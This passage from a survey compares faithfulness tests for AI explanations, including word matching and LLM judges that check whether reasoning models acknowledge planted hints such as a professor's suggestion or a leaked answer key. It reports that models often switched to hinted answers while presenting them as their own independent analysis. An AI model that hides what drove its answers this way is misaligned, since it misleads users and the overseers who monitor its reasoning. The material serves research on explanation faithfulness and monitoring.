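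Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether comparing explanations with human rationales could replace these tests. For three models on the sentence pairs, they measured the overlap between the words the explanation selected and the words human annotators had marked. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.04 and 0.04, so explanations that matched human judgement were no more likely to pass this test than those that didn't. With 351 to 493 texts per model and method, they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but not a strong one.

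Finally, Basu and Chakraborty compared their verdicts with those of the raw ERASER scores, using the reasoning steps of ten larger LLMs in place of words. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive (McNemar's statistic is about 38). ERASER was therefore much more lenient at the pass mark of 0.5 that they gave it. A higher pass mark would not remove every disagreement, because Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of only 19%, while Kimi had 0.48 and 53% on medical questions.

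### Which tests agree?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) reported in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that different faithfulness tests ranked explanations differently. Barr and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* for classifiers that use tabular data rather than text, and warned that users had no clear way to choose the most faithful explanation.

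Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree more often than the example of "never" and "enjoyable" might suggest. Results from Hase and colleagues allow a rough check using three explanation methods that do not search directly for a good score on either test (LIME, Integrated Gradients and Anchors). Comparing each pair of methods on five datasets with two kinds of training gives 30 comparisons, and the same method scores better on both tests in 29. The exception is LIME against Anchors on the sentence pairs with ordinary training. The comparisons are not independent, since LIME wins nearly all of those it is in, and the scores are averages over hundreds of texts, which can hide conflicts on individual texts.

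In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated correlations between the tests. They trained BERT-based classifiers to detect hate speech and offensive language in English and Portuguese social media posts, and used the attention weights as explanations. Each correlation is across nine or ten versions of the classifier, not across individual explanations.

| Scores compared | English | Portuguese | A negative value means |
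|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, words deleted | −0.52 | −0.74 | agreement |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, words faded | −0.67 | −0.90 | agreement |
| Comprehensiveness, deleted and faded | 0.41 | 0.01 | disagreement |
| Sufficiency, deleted and faded | −0.46 | −0.21 | disagreement |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly agree in Muscato and colleagues' results, although they describe the negative correlations between the two tests as a trade-off. They calculated the correlations from the raw scores, and a low sufficiency score is good, so a correlation of −0.52 means that the versions with better comprehensiveness tended to have better sufficiency as well.

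The English figure is very uncertain. With ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.87 to 0.16. One version did badly on both tests, and without it the correlation becomes 0.19, which would indicate slight disagreement. The Portuguese figure is less uncertain, with an interval from about −0.94 to −0.15.

In the lower half of the table, deleted and faded sufficiency are negatively correlated, even though they are supposed to measure the same thing and low scores are good for both. In this small sample, two different tests that altered the text in the same way agreed better than two versions of the same test that altered it differently.

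*DocXEval* covers more tests, but on multimodal documents such as forms, receipts and scanned letters. It compares how the tests rank 13 explanation methods across eight datasets and four models, two of which use the layout or the page image as well as the words. Five tests gave strongly correlated rankings: sufficiency, the equivalents of leave-one-out correlation and its version for sets of features, and two that track the output as features are removed in order of importance. Infidelity did not correlate with any other test, and neither did monotonicity, which checks whether the output changes steadily as features change in order of importance.

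Infidelity and monotonicity barely separated the methods, so those last two results don't show that they favoured different explanations, only that neither test produced a meaningful ranking to compare with the others. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every method except the two based on attention. Monotonicity is pass or fail, and a little noise was enough to make almost every explanation fail.

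### Agreement through shared machinery

Tests that agree tend to alter the text in similar ways. In *DocXEval*, the five correlated tests all replace features with the same placeholders and group them in the same way, while infidelity adds noise. The hate-speech correlations fit this pattern, since tests agreed more when they altered the text in the same way. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* accordingly recommends comparing such scores only when the alterations are identical.

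Some of the agreement between tests probably reflects real differences between explanations, not just the tests' shared methods. Another test in *DocXEval*, monotonicity correlation, uses the same placeholders as the five but correlates only weakly with one of them. In ICE, deletion and infill gave the same verdict in 23 of 28 comparisons, although they leave very different text behind. Measuring how much of the agreement reflects real differences would require comparing, say, comprehensiveness under deletion with sufficiency under infill, which none of these studies did.

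A test can also share methods or assumptions with the explanation it evaluates. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they list how to define an absent feature as one of the choices involved. A test that removes words has to make the same choice. Crothers and colleagues warn that altering words one at a time and correlating the results with an attribution comes close to checking one explanation against another.

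*DocXEval* illustrates the risk that a test will favor explanation methods that work the way it does. Feature ablation explains an output by replacing each feature with a placeholder and recording the change, and occlusion does the same with a sliding window. Leave-one-out correlation makes nearly the same replacements, with the same placeholders, and compares the changes with the explanation. Feature ablation and occlusion scored well ahead of the other methods on this test, as one would expect even if the placeholders were misleading.

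## Do word matching and LLM judges agree about written explanations?

Word matching and LLM judges both check whether a written explanation mentions an addition to the input that changed the label. Young compared word matching backed by a panel of LLM judges with a single separate judge. The verdicts matched in 73% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.28. They differed partly because the checks test for different things and partly because LLM judges disagree with one another.

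### Inserting a word and looking for it

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the Counterfactual Test. It has three steps:

1. Insert a word, or a few adjacent words, into the input.
2. Rerun the classifier and continue only if the label changes.
3. Check whether the explanation of the new label contains any of the inserted words. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

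In one of their examples, a model classified how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a musician in a black suit. Its label was "neutral", meaning that the sentence neither follows from the description nor contradicts it, and its explanation was that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the label to "contradiction". The new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour, so it fails the test.

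Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to versions of T5-base, a small language model, that they had trained to give both labels and explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also tried insertions from a second model trained for the purpose. Together these changed the label for 57% to 67% of inputs. They found an explanation that omitted the inserted text for 49% to 58% of those inputs on sentence pairs, and for 74% to 88% on two datasets of commonsense questions. They stress that these rates don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. One such omission is enough to count against an input, so trying more insertions tends to raise the rate. They also concede that an inserted word may change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text.

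Their definition depends on whether the explanation shares the inserted word's meaning, but their program only searched for the word itself. One of them read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases, so word matching was adequate for the models that wrote them. But those models had learned from human-written explanations in the same datasets, and a general-purpose LLM may vary its wording more.

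An example from Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, shows what can go wrong. The text describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the model must judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" moved Llama2-70B from "neutral" to "contradiction". The first explanation in the table is the model's own, and the other two are invented:

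| Explanation | Contains "joyous"? | Gives the horses' mood as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." | Yes | Yes |
| "The horses are in high spirits, so they are not scrawny." | No | Yes |
| "Four joyous horses pull a carriage, and scrawny horses are too weak for that." | Yes | No |

Word matching fails the second explanation because of a paraphrase and passes the third because that explanation repeats part of the input. It can also count a word as present when it isn't, because Siegel and colleagues accept any matching string of letters. For example, a search for "old" would succeed on "holding".

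### Why repeating the whole input passes

Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. The explanation would always include the inserted word, but it wouldn't show the reader which words mattered. The test doesn't penalize this because it ignores insertions that leave the label unchanged. It also counts a rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% as a change, but not a rise from 1% to 49%.

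Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, keeps all the insertions and measures the size of each one's effect:

effect = ½ × sum over labels of |probability after − probability before|

The effect is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they move entirely to other labels. For "joyous" it was 0.7. The test score is the correlation, over all insertions, between the effect and whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if not). To score high, explanations must mention influential words and leave out the rest. If every explanation repeats the whole input, the mention value is always 1, so it cannot correlate with the effect. A model that repeated its input at random would score about zero.

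The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same explanations. These are the results for Llama2-70B when it gave its answer first and then explained it:

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the Counterfactual Test | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice commonsense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

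ECQA has the best result on the Counterfactual Test and the worst on the correlational one. Siegel and colleagues suggest this is because ECQA explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 75 models, found that the Counterfactual Test explained 9% of the variation in correlational scores, while a simplified correlation that records only whether the label changed explained 92%. The two tests therefore differ mostly because the correlational test includes words that made no difference, not because it measures effects more finely.

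The follow-up also found that correlation has a length problem of its own. Let h be the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, f the share of other inserted words that they mention, and k the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. The simplified correlation is then

correlation = √k × (h − f) / √((hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f))

Here are two invented styles of explanation:

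| Style | h | f | Correlation if 2% of insertions change the label | Correlation if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Long | 90% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The short explanations score higher when influential words are rare, and the long ones score higher when such words are common, even though neither style changes. Influential words are usually rare. On ComVE, only 1.4% of random insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and asking the model for concise explanations raised its scores. The correlational successor to the Counterfactual Test therefore tends to reward short explanations, whereas the original test rewards long ones.

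Siegel and colleagues propose asking a model for explanations of several lengths and plotting h against f for each. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they identify the influential words perfectly. The area doesn't depend on how many insertions change the label. By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones of the same family. The measure still relies on word matching, so it counts a paraphrase as an omission.

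Sun reports the more basic objection that all of these tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they may measure only whether the model is consistent, not whether the same internal process produced the label and the explanation.

### From single words to hints

For LLMs that reason before answering, researchers usually plant a hint rather than a single word. A model can refer to a hint in many ways, so word matching requires a list of patterns. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such a list. One group of patterns matches phrases like "given hint" or "the prompt says". Another matches a word such as "discrepancy" within 120 characters of a word such as "professor". The method is fast and gives the same result every time, but adding patterns creates new ways to produce false matches. For example, one pattern matches an incorrect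 hinted value together with a phrase like "the answer should be". A model could match it by stating its conclusion, without ever referring to the hint.

An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its verdict depends on the criterion in its prompt. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a deliberately lenient prompt that accepts any sign that the model was aware of the hint, even if the model rejects the suggestion. *CRoS* (2026) requires the reasoning to acknowledge explicitly that the hint influenced the answer. If a model writes, "You suggested C, and my own calculation confirms it," the explanation should pass the lenient judge but probably not the strict one. A lenient judge measures something closer to what word matching measures than to what a strict judge measures.

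### Young's comparison

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. Three methods then checked the reasoning in the 10,276 influenced cases, where the model had switched to the hinted answer:

- Word matching used 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" (74.4% passed).
- The combined method sent cases without a match to three LLM judges, who decided by majority vote (82.6% passed).
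- Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, judged every case separately (69.7% passed).

According to Young's companion paper *Lie to Me* (2026), the panel and Sonnet received the same prompt to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer or only mentioned it. The combined method therefore mixes two standards, because a case that matches a pattern passes without any judge considering whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

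Agreement between the combined method and Sonnet varied greatly with the kind of hint:

| Hint | Both pass | Only combined method passes | Only Sonnet passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor favours the answer) | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly chose it before) | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 50.9% | 0.11 |
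| Metadata (tags in the question contain an answer key) | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Grader (an automatic grader expects the answer) | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| Unethical (the answer comes from a stolen answer key) | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 82.3% | 0.35 |

For sycophancy hints, the combined method passed 1,978 of the 2,034 cases (97.2%) and Sonnet passed 1,097 (53.9%). The kappa follows from the table:

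raw agreement = (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 56.5%

chance agreement = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 53.7%

kappa = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Kappa is this low because Sonnet was much stricter than the combined method, not because their verdicts were almost unrelated. Sonnet passed only two cases that the combined method failed. With pass rates so far apart, the highest possible kappa is 0.064, so the two methods agreed about as well as their pass rates allowed.

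For the grader hints, by contrast, the pass rates were only 2.9 percentage points apart, but the methods disagreed on 543 individual cases (19%). The disagreements ran in both directions and largely cancelled out, so Young's conclusion that the choice of method barely matters for this kind of hint is true of the overall rate but not of individual cases. Kappa was 0.42, and the maximum possible with those pass rates was 0.91.

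Young published these kappas only for the combined method, so none of them measures agreement between word matching alone and a judge. For sycophancy hints, leaving out the panel probably makes little difference. The patterns alone passed 96.8% of those cases, about nine cases fewer than the combined method, so their kappa with Sonnet must be between roughly 0.05 and 0.07. The effect is less clear for all hints together. Young's pattern rates for the five kinds of hint average 81.9%, but the overall figure is 74.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The panel passed about 840 cases that the patterns had not if the overall figure is right, or about 70 if the separate rates are.

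Young's rates give a Spearman correlation of 0.63 between the model rankings from word matching alone and from Sonnet, close to the 0.67 for the combined method. Qwen3.5-27B again falls furthest and OLMo-3.1-32B again rises furthest. Much of Qwen's fall is probably due to how it writes about the professor, since Sonnet passed 24.2% of its sycophancy cases but 96.4% of its grader cases. Strictness cannot explain OLMo's rise, because Sonnet passed more of its cases (81.0%) than the combined method did (71.9%).

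The choice of text to check can matter even more than the choice of method. Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to explain anything.

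### Mention or dependence?

Young attributes the disagreement to two ideas of what makes an explanation faithful. In a typical sycophancy case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes, "I also arrive at B." Word matching classifies this explanation as faithful because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet judges it unfaithful because it presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis.

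One reason to accept a mention is that it tells someone monitoring the model that a professor's opinion was in the prompt, so they can check whether it swayed the answer. The reason to require the explanation to acknowledge dependence is that the model chose a different answer without the professor's remark, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. If faithfulness means accuracy about what drove the output, Sonnet's verdict is probably the better one here. This is uncertain because Young ran each question only once with and once without each hint, and a few answers may have changed for some other reason.

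Sonnet can also pass explanations that word matching fails. For example, a model given a metadata hint writes that D "appears most consistent with the expected format". Word matching finds nothing because the sentence doesn't name the metadata or the answer key, but Sonnet counts "expected format" as an indirect reference to the hint. A stricter reader might object that a user who hadn't seen the hint would never guess from this phrase that the prompt contained the answer.

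Young describes the gap between the methods as a difference in definition rather than measurement error. That fits the sycophancy hints well, but it cannot explain all the disagreement. A case fails the combined method only if no pattern matches and the panel also votes against it. Sonnet, given the same prompt, passed 722 of the 1,791 cases that failed this way, or 40%. In these 722 cases, which make up about a quarter of all the disagreements, Sonnet and the panel reached different verdicts. The panel saw reasoning cut to 4,000 characters, which may explain some of these cases if Sonnet saw more.

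Human labels could show which judge was right in those cases, but Young collected none. Young instead used the agreement between the two methods to check their quality, and a kappa of 0.28 is weak evidence that they are reliable.

### How accurate are the judges?

Arcuschin and colleagues compared LLM judges with people. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses about hiring, loans and university admissions, marking whether each response cited a given factor as a reason for the decision. They agreed with a kappa of 0.74. Eight LLM judges matched the human consensus in 84% to 90% of cases.

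The judges had the most trouble with cases that people also found difficult. The five judges with published breakdowns had error rates of 4% to 10% on the 79 clear cases and 24% to 48% on the 21 uncertain ones. A common error was to treat any mention of an applicant's education or work history as a reason for the decision. LLM judges can therefore mistake a mention of a factor for a sign that the decision depended on it, even when they are instructed to look for dependence.

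Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked two judges on 100 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The judges were 80% and 87% accurate, which looks similar to the results of Arcuschin and colleagues. The kappas, calculated here from the published error rates for Zaman and Srivastava, are very different:

| Judge | Checked by | Accuracy | Kappa |
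|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Arcuschin and colleagues | 90% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Arcuschin and colleagues | 85% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | Zaman and Srivastava | 87% | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Zaman and Srivastava | 80% | 0.22 |

Arcuschin and colleagues balanced their sample, but only 16 of Zaman and Srivastava's 100 explanations acknowledged the hint. A judge that always answered "no" would have been 84% accurate on those 100, better than gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b found 5 of the 16 acknowledgements and wrongly reported one in 9 other explanations. GPT-4o found 4 and wrongly reported 1.

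GPT-4o was the more accurate judge on individual explanations but gave the worse estimate of how many acknowledge the hint. The true share is 16%. GPT-4o's judgments would put it at 5%, while gpt-oss-20b's would put it at 14% because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out.

Two further checks were more favourable to LLM judges. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority of three people on 93.6% of 500 explanations, and most disagreements concerned weak or indirect references to the hint. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the judges found 86% of the true positives and 91% of their positive verdicts were correct, but the check used only 15 items for each combination of judge and task.

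A judge's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Sonnet was 85% accurate on loan and job applications, but we can't infer from this how often it was right about Young's hints, because the prompt, the texts and the share of acknowledgements were all different.

### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Even a perfect judge could determine only whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation can leave out the hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a model's computation has to omit something. On this view, many explanations that fail these checks are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

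Zaman and Srivastava had models answer the same hinted question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with a professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16, but with metadata hints it barely rose as k increased. They take the contrast as a sign that the professor's hint shaped the reasoning throughout, even when the model didn't mention it.

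Different acknowledgment rates in single attempts could be enough to produce the same contrast. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor's hint in 17% of single attempts and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If attempts were independent, Gemma would have a 95% chance of acknowledging the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, and a 7% chance for the metadata hint. The sampling result therefore doesn't show that the explanations that omitted the hint were faithful, and a user normally sees only one explanation.

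Their other main argument is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it, and supplied this reasoning with the original question but no hint. With reasoning from the professor's hint, the probability of the hinted answer rose for all three of the smaller models on all three datasets. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterwards. Some tests that rerun the model also pass many of the explanations that fail for omitting the hint.

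This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it reveals what caused the answer. In the loan example, a paragraph about the applicant's debts may have moved the model towards rejection. But if the model wrote it because of the applicant's religion, the paragraph would still mislead a reader looking for discrimination.

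## Do tests that query a model about written explanations agree?

Several tests of written explanations need no planted hint. They turn the explanation into new input, edit it, or give it to an observer, and then check how a model responds. When researchers have run two of these tests on the same explanations, the results have often disagreed. In the most detailed comparison, by Dhaini and colleagues, two tests gave opposite results on half of 5,396 explanations.

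A single false explanation shows how the tests differ. Suppose an LLM labels film reviews the same way the simple classifier does, giving "Spielberg" a large weight and "enjoyable" a small one. It labels "Spielberg has made an enjoyable film" positive and explains, "The reviewer enjoyed the film."

### Rebuilding the input

Atanasova and colleagues' second test, input reconstruction, builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives it the same label. Here the new input would be "The reviewer enjoyed the film". The model labels it negative because it lacks the word "Spielberg", so the explanation fails. Like sufficiency for a rationale, input reconstruction tests whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the label.

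The hard part is extracting the reasons from free text. For sentence pairs, many explanations follow a template such as "X is the same as Y", so Atanasova and colleagues used X and Y as the new pair. One model explained the label "neutral" with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given the new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, so the explanation failed the test. For ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that defies common sense, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation.

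They could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the sentence pairs. About 17% to 24% of the rebuilt pairs failed the test, compared with 23% to 40% on ComVE. The Counterfactual Test inserts a word and looks for it in the explanation. Of the four versions of their model that they tested on ComVE, the one with the fewest failures on the Counterfactual Test had the most failures on this one.

### Editing the review or the explanation

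Madsen and colleagues call their approach a self-consistency check. In one form, the model edits the input so that its own label should reverse, then classifies the edited text in a new session, because a model that has just been asked for a different label may simply comply. In their example, an LLM rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked to edit the CV so that the answer would be "yes", it changed the degree to computer science. It accepted the edited CV in the new session, so the explanation passed. The LLM in the Spielberg example might change "enjoyable" to "dull", but the label would stay positive, so the explanation would fail.

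Dhaini and colleagues adapted this check to free text by editing the explanation instead of the input. The model first answers the question with its explanation as context. It then minimally edits the explanation to support a different answer, and answers again in a new session. The explanation passes if the model switches to the intended answer.

With this change, the test measures whether the model follows the explanation it is given instead of checking a claim about the review. For example, when "The reviewer enjoyed the film" becomes "The reviewer did not enjoy the film", a model that accepts the new sentence as true will answer "negative", so the false explanation passes.

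### The three parts of LExT

Shailya and colleagues introduced LExT, a framework for evaluating written explanations, in 2025. Its faithfulness score is the average of three parts, which Dhaini and colleagues implemented as follows:

- **Question answering:** The model writes at least five questions that the explanation can answer. In a new session, it judges whether the explanation answers each one. The score is the share of questions answered.
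- **Counterfactual stability:** The model rewrites the explanation to support another answer. The score is 1 if its own answer then changes and 0 if not.
- **Contextual faithfulness:** The model names the five words that mattered most. If it still gives an answer with all five removed, the score is 0. If it reports that the information is insufficient, the words are removed one at a time, and the score is the share of removals after which it reports this again.

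The first part has little to do with faithfulness, because the questions come from the explanation itself. "The reviewer enjoyed the film" answers "Did the reviewer enjoy the film?" regardless of what led the model to its label. The second part is nearly the same as the adapted self-consistency check, except that it accepts any change of answer and doesn't require minimal edits. The third part gives a low score when several words each support the answer on their own.

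### Helping an observer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer (a person or another model) predict the classifier's output. An observer who believed that the reviewer's enjoyment drove the label would wrongly predict a negative label for "Spielberg has made a dull film".

Researchers often ask the observer to predict the same output that the explanation is about, but the explanation may reveal the label. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that an explanation of the form "A is not a B" suggests a contradiction between two sentences, whatever A and B are. Leakage-adjusted simulatability scores the explanations that reveal the label separately from those that don't, then averages the two results.

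Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, avoid the problem differently. They train a "student" model on 10 or 20 reviews, along with the classifier's labels and explanations, then have it predict the classifier's labels for new reviews without explanations. The test scores a set of explanations as a whole, so it cannot identify which ones are faithful.

### Comparing the influence of each word

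Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer. This estimate, called a Shapley value, is the average change in the answer's probability when the word joins random subsets of the other words.
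2. Divide each word's contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions of all the words.
3. Do the same for every word that the model generates in the explanation, and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists.

If a_j is the share of input word j in the answer and e_j its share in the explanation, then

CC-SHAP = sum of a_j × e_j / (√(sum of a_j²) × √(sum of e_j²))

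CC-SHAP scores run from −1 to 1. In the Spielberg example, "Spielberg" has a share of 0.83 in the answer and "enjoyable" has a share of 0.17. If their shares in the explanation were 0.10 and 0.90, the score would be 0.30.

Parcalabescu and Frank see their method's not needing specially edited inputs as an advantage. But the method must still mask random parts of the input to estimate the contributions, so it shares the problems of tests that remove words.

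A more serious limitation is that CC-SHAP does not account for what the explanation means. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath raise this objection to attribution-based tests in general in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*. For example, the explanation "The label has nothing to do with Spielberg" is false, but it could still get a high score because the word "Spielberg" in the review would probably have a strong influence on the model when it wrote that sentence.

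The score also depends on how one estimates and compares the contributions. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to about 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, using attribution methods that take less compute. On the commonsense questions in ECQA, the larger model scored higher for consistency with LIME and cosine similarity (0.08 against 0.02), while the smaller one scored higher with LIME and rank correlation (0.22 against 0.18). With a version of Integrated Gradients, both results reversed. The same pattern appeared on both of the other datasets with complete results.

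Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it gives different explanations of the same answer more widely spread scores. That spread is useful for training a model, but it isn't evidence that the scores are more accurate. The researchers also found that training a model to score better with one attribution method did not improve its score with the other.

### Eleven models on the same tasks

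Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and several earlier tests on 11 open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. Llama 2 7B's pass rate on sentence pairs ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test.

That range exaggerates the disagreement, because the tests did not all judge the same explanations. The 65% is for explanations that the model wrote after answering, while the 1% is for reasoning that it wrote before answering, with a suggested answer planted in the prompt. The two tests from Atanasova and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, since both judge explanations written after the answer. These are the results for six of the 11 models on ComVE:

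| Model | Passed Counterfactual Test | Passed input reconstruction | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 76% | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 86% | 19% | −0.03 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 75% | 48% | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 22% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Falcon 40B | 17% | 0% | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 35% | 100% | 0.00 |

Across all 11 models, the Spearman correlation between the two pass rates is 0.18 (95% interval about −0.47 to 0.70). GPT-2's perfect score on input reconstruction doesn't show that its explanations are good, because the test favors models that keep their answer, and GPT-2 seldom changes its answer when the input changes. It chose the right sentence only 49% of the time, about the rate of guessing.

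Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP agreed with the Counterfactual Test more often than with any other test, judging by correlations within each combination of model and task. But models with higher average scores on one of the two tests did not tend to have higher average scores on the other. The correlation between these averages is −0.03 on sentence pairs, −0.13 on questions about what a pronoun refers to, and −0.54 on ComVE. With 11 models, all three correlations are compatible with no relationship.

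Two of the other tests alter the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One adds a mistake, and the reasoning passes if the answer changes. The other rewords the beginning of the reasoning, which passes if the answer stays the same. Reasoning that determines the answer should pass both tests, so the two pass rates should total nearly 200%. On these three tasks, they total between 79% and 115% for every model.

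That is roughly what we would expect if the models changed their answers as often after a harmless rewording as after a mistake. On sentence pairs, Falcon 7B passed the first test in 5% of cases and the second in 99%, and the two tests ranked the 11 models in almost opposite orders (correlation of −0.93). Both pass rates seem to depend mainly on how easily a model's answer changes, which raises the pass rate on one test and lowers it on the other.

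### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank raise the same objection that Sun reports, and apply it to their own measure too. They argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. Even a model trained to conceal its motives might be perfectly consistent. They argue that judging faithfulness would require looking inside the model, and even then it is unclear how similar the computations behind the answer and the explanation would need to be.

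Admoni and colleagues accept this argument and call their own measure self-consistency. Madsen and colleagues still use the term faithfulness. They argue that a model's list of the words it needs to determine the sentiment is a claim about its behaviour, and that removing those words tests the claim. They add that a model may not need insight into its own workings. If it imitates people well enough both when classifying and when explaining, its explanations will be consistent with its behaviour, which they consider faithful.

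*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal signals and records how the output changes, to compare the causes of the model's answer with the causes of its explanation. This examines the model's computation more directly, but like CC-SHAP, it tests whether the answer and the explanation have similar causes rather than whether the explanation is true.

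How much the objection matters depends on the kind of explanation. "The label depended on 'Spielberg'" relates the model's output to its input, so one can check it by changing the review. Matching outputs cannot confirm an explanation that also describes the model's reasoning steps. The objection is strongest against tests that edit only the explanation, because a model may follow an explanation that had no part in its original answer.

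### Opposite verdicts on half the explanations

Dhaini and colleagues compared the LExT score with the adapted self-consistency check on explanations from four LLMs. On ECQA, the tests disagreed on 36% of the explanations for Mistral-7B, 51% for GPT-4o-mini, 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 54% for Llama-3.3-70B. For all four models, most of the disputed explanations passed only LExT. This table combines the four models for each dataset:

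| Dataset | Possible answers | Disagreement (range across models) | Disputed explanations that only LExT passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 5 | 48% (36–54%) | 70% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 3 | 46% (38–52%) | 62% |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 2 | 51% (49–55%) | 46% |
| Boolean expressions | 2 | 53% (47–60%) | 49% |
| Causal judgement | 2 | 53% (44–62%) | 31% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | Any number | 52% (43–67%) | 92% |

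The direction of disagreement is consistent across models on three of the six datasets (ECQA, the sentence pairs and the maths problems), although Dhaini and colleagues describe it as consistent within every dataset. On each of the other three, the direction is reversed for one model. On the Boolean expressions, for example, 87% of Llama-3.3-70B's disputed explanations passed only LExT, compared with 24% of GPT-4o-mini's.

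We can't calculate kappa exactly because the published counts don't include how many explanations passed both tests. But we can calculate its maximum, which occurs when the explanations on which the tests agree are split equally between passing both and failing both. Across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, this maximum ranges from −0.11 to 0.29. It is below 0.05 in 15 of them, so in most cases the two tests agreed, at best, barely more often than expected by chance.

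The more possible answers a task has, the larger the share of disputed explanations that passed only LExT. This may be partly because the two editing steps differ. Suppose a model answers 12 to a maths problem and edits its explanation to support 15, but answers 14 after reading the edited version. This passes the stability part of LExT because the answer changed, but fails the self-consistency check because the answer should have been 15. This can't happen when there are only two possible answers. Six datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and the choice of pass mark also affects these shares.

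Dhaini and colleagues meant that pass mark, the 75th percentile of the LExT scores, to treat the top quarter of explanations as faithful, but it often let more through. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the explanations that passed only LExT already make up more than a quarter of the total, and for Mistral-7B on maths problems they make up 63%.

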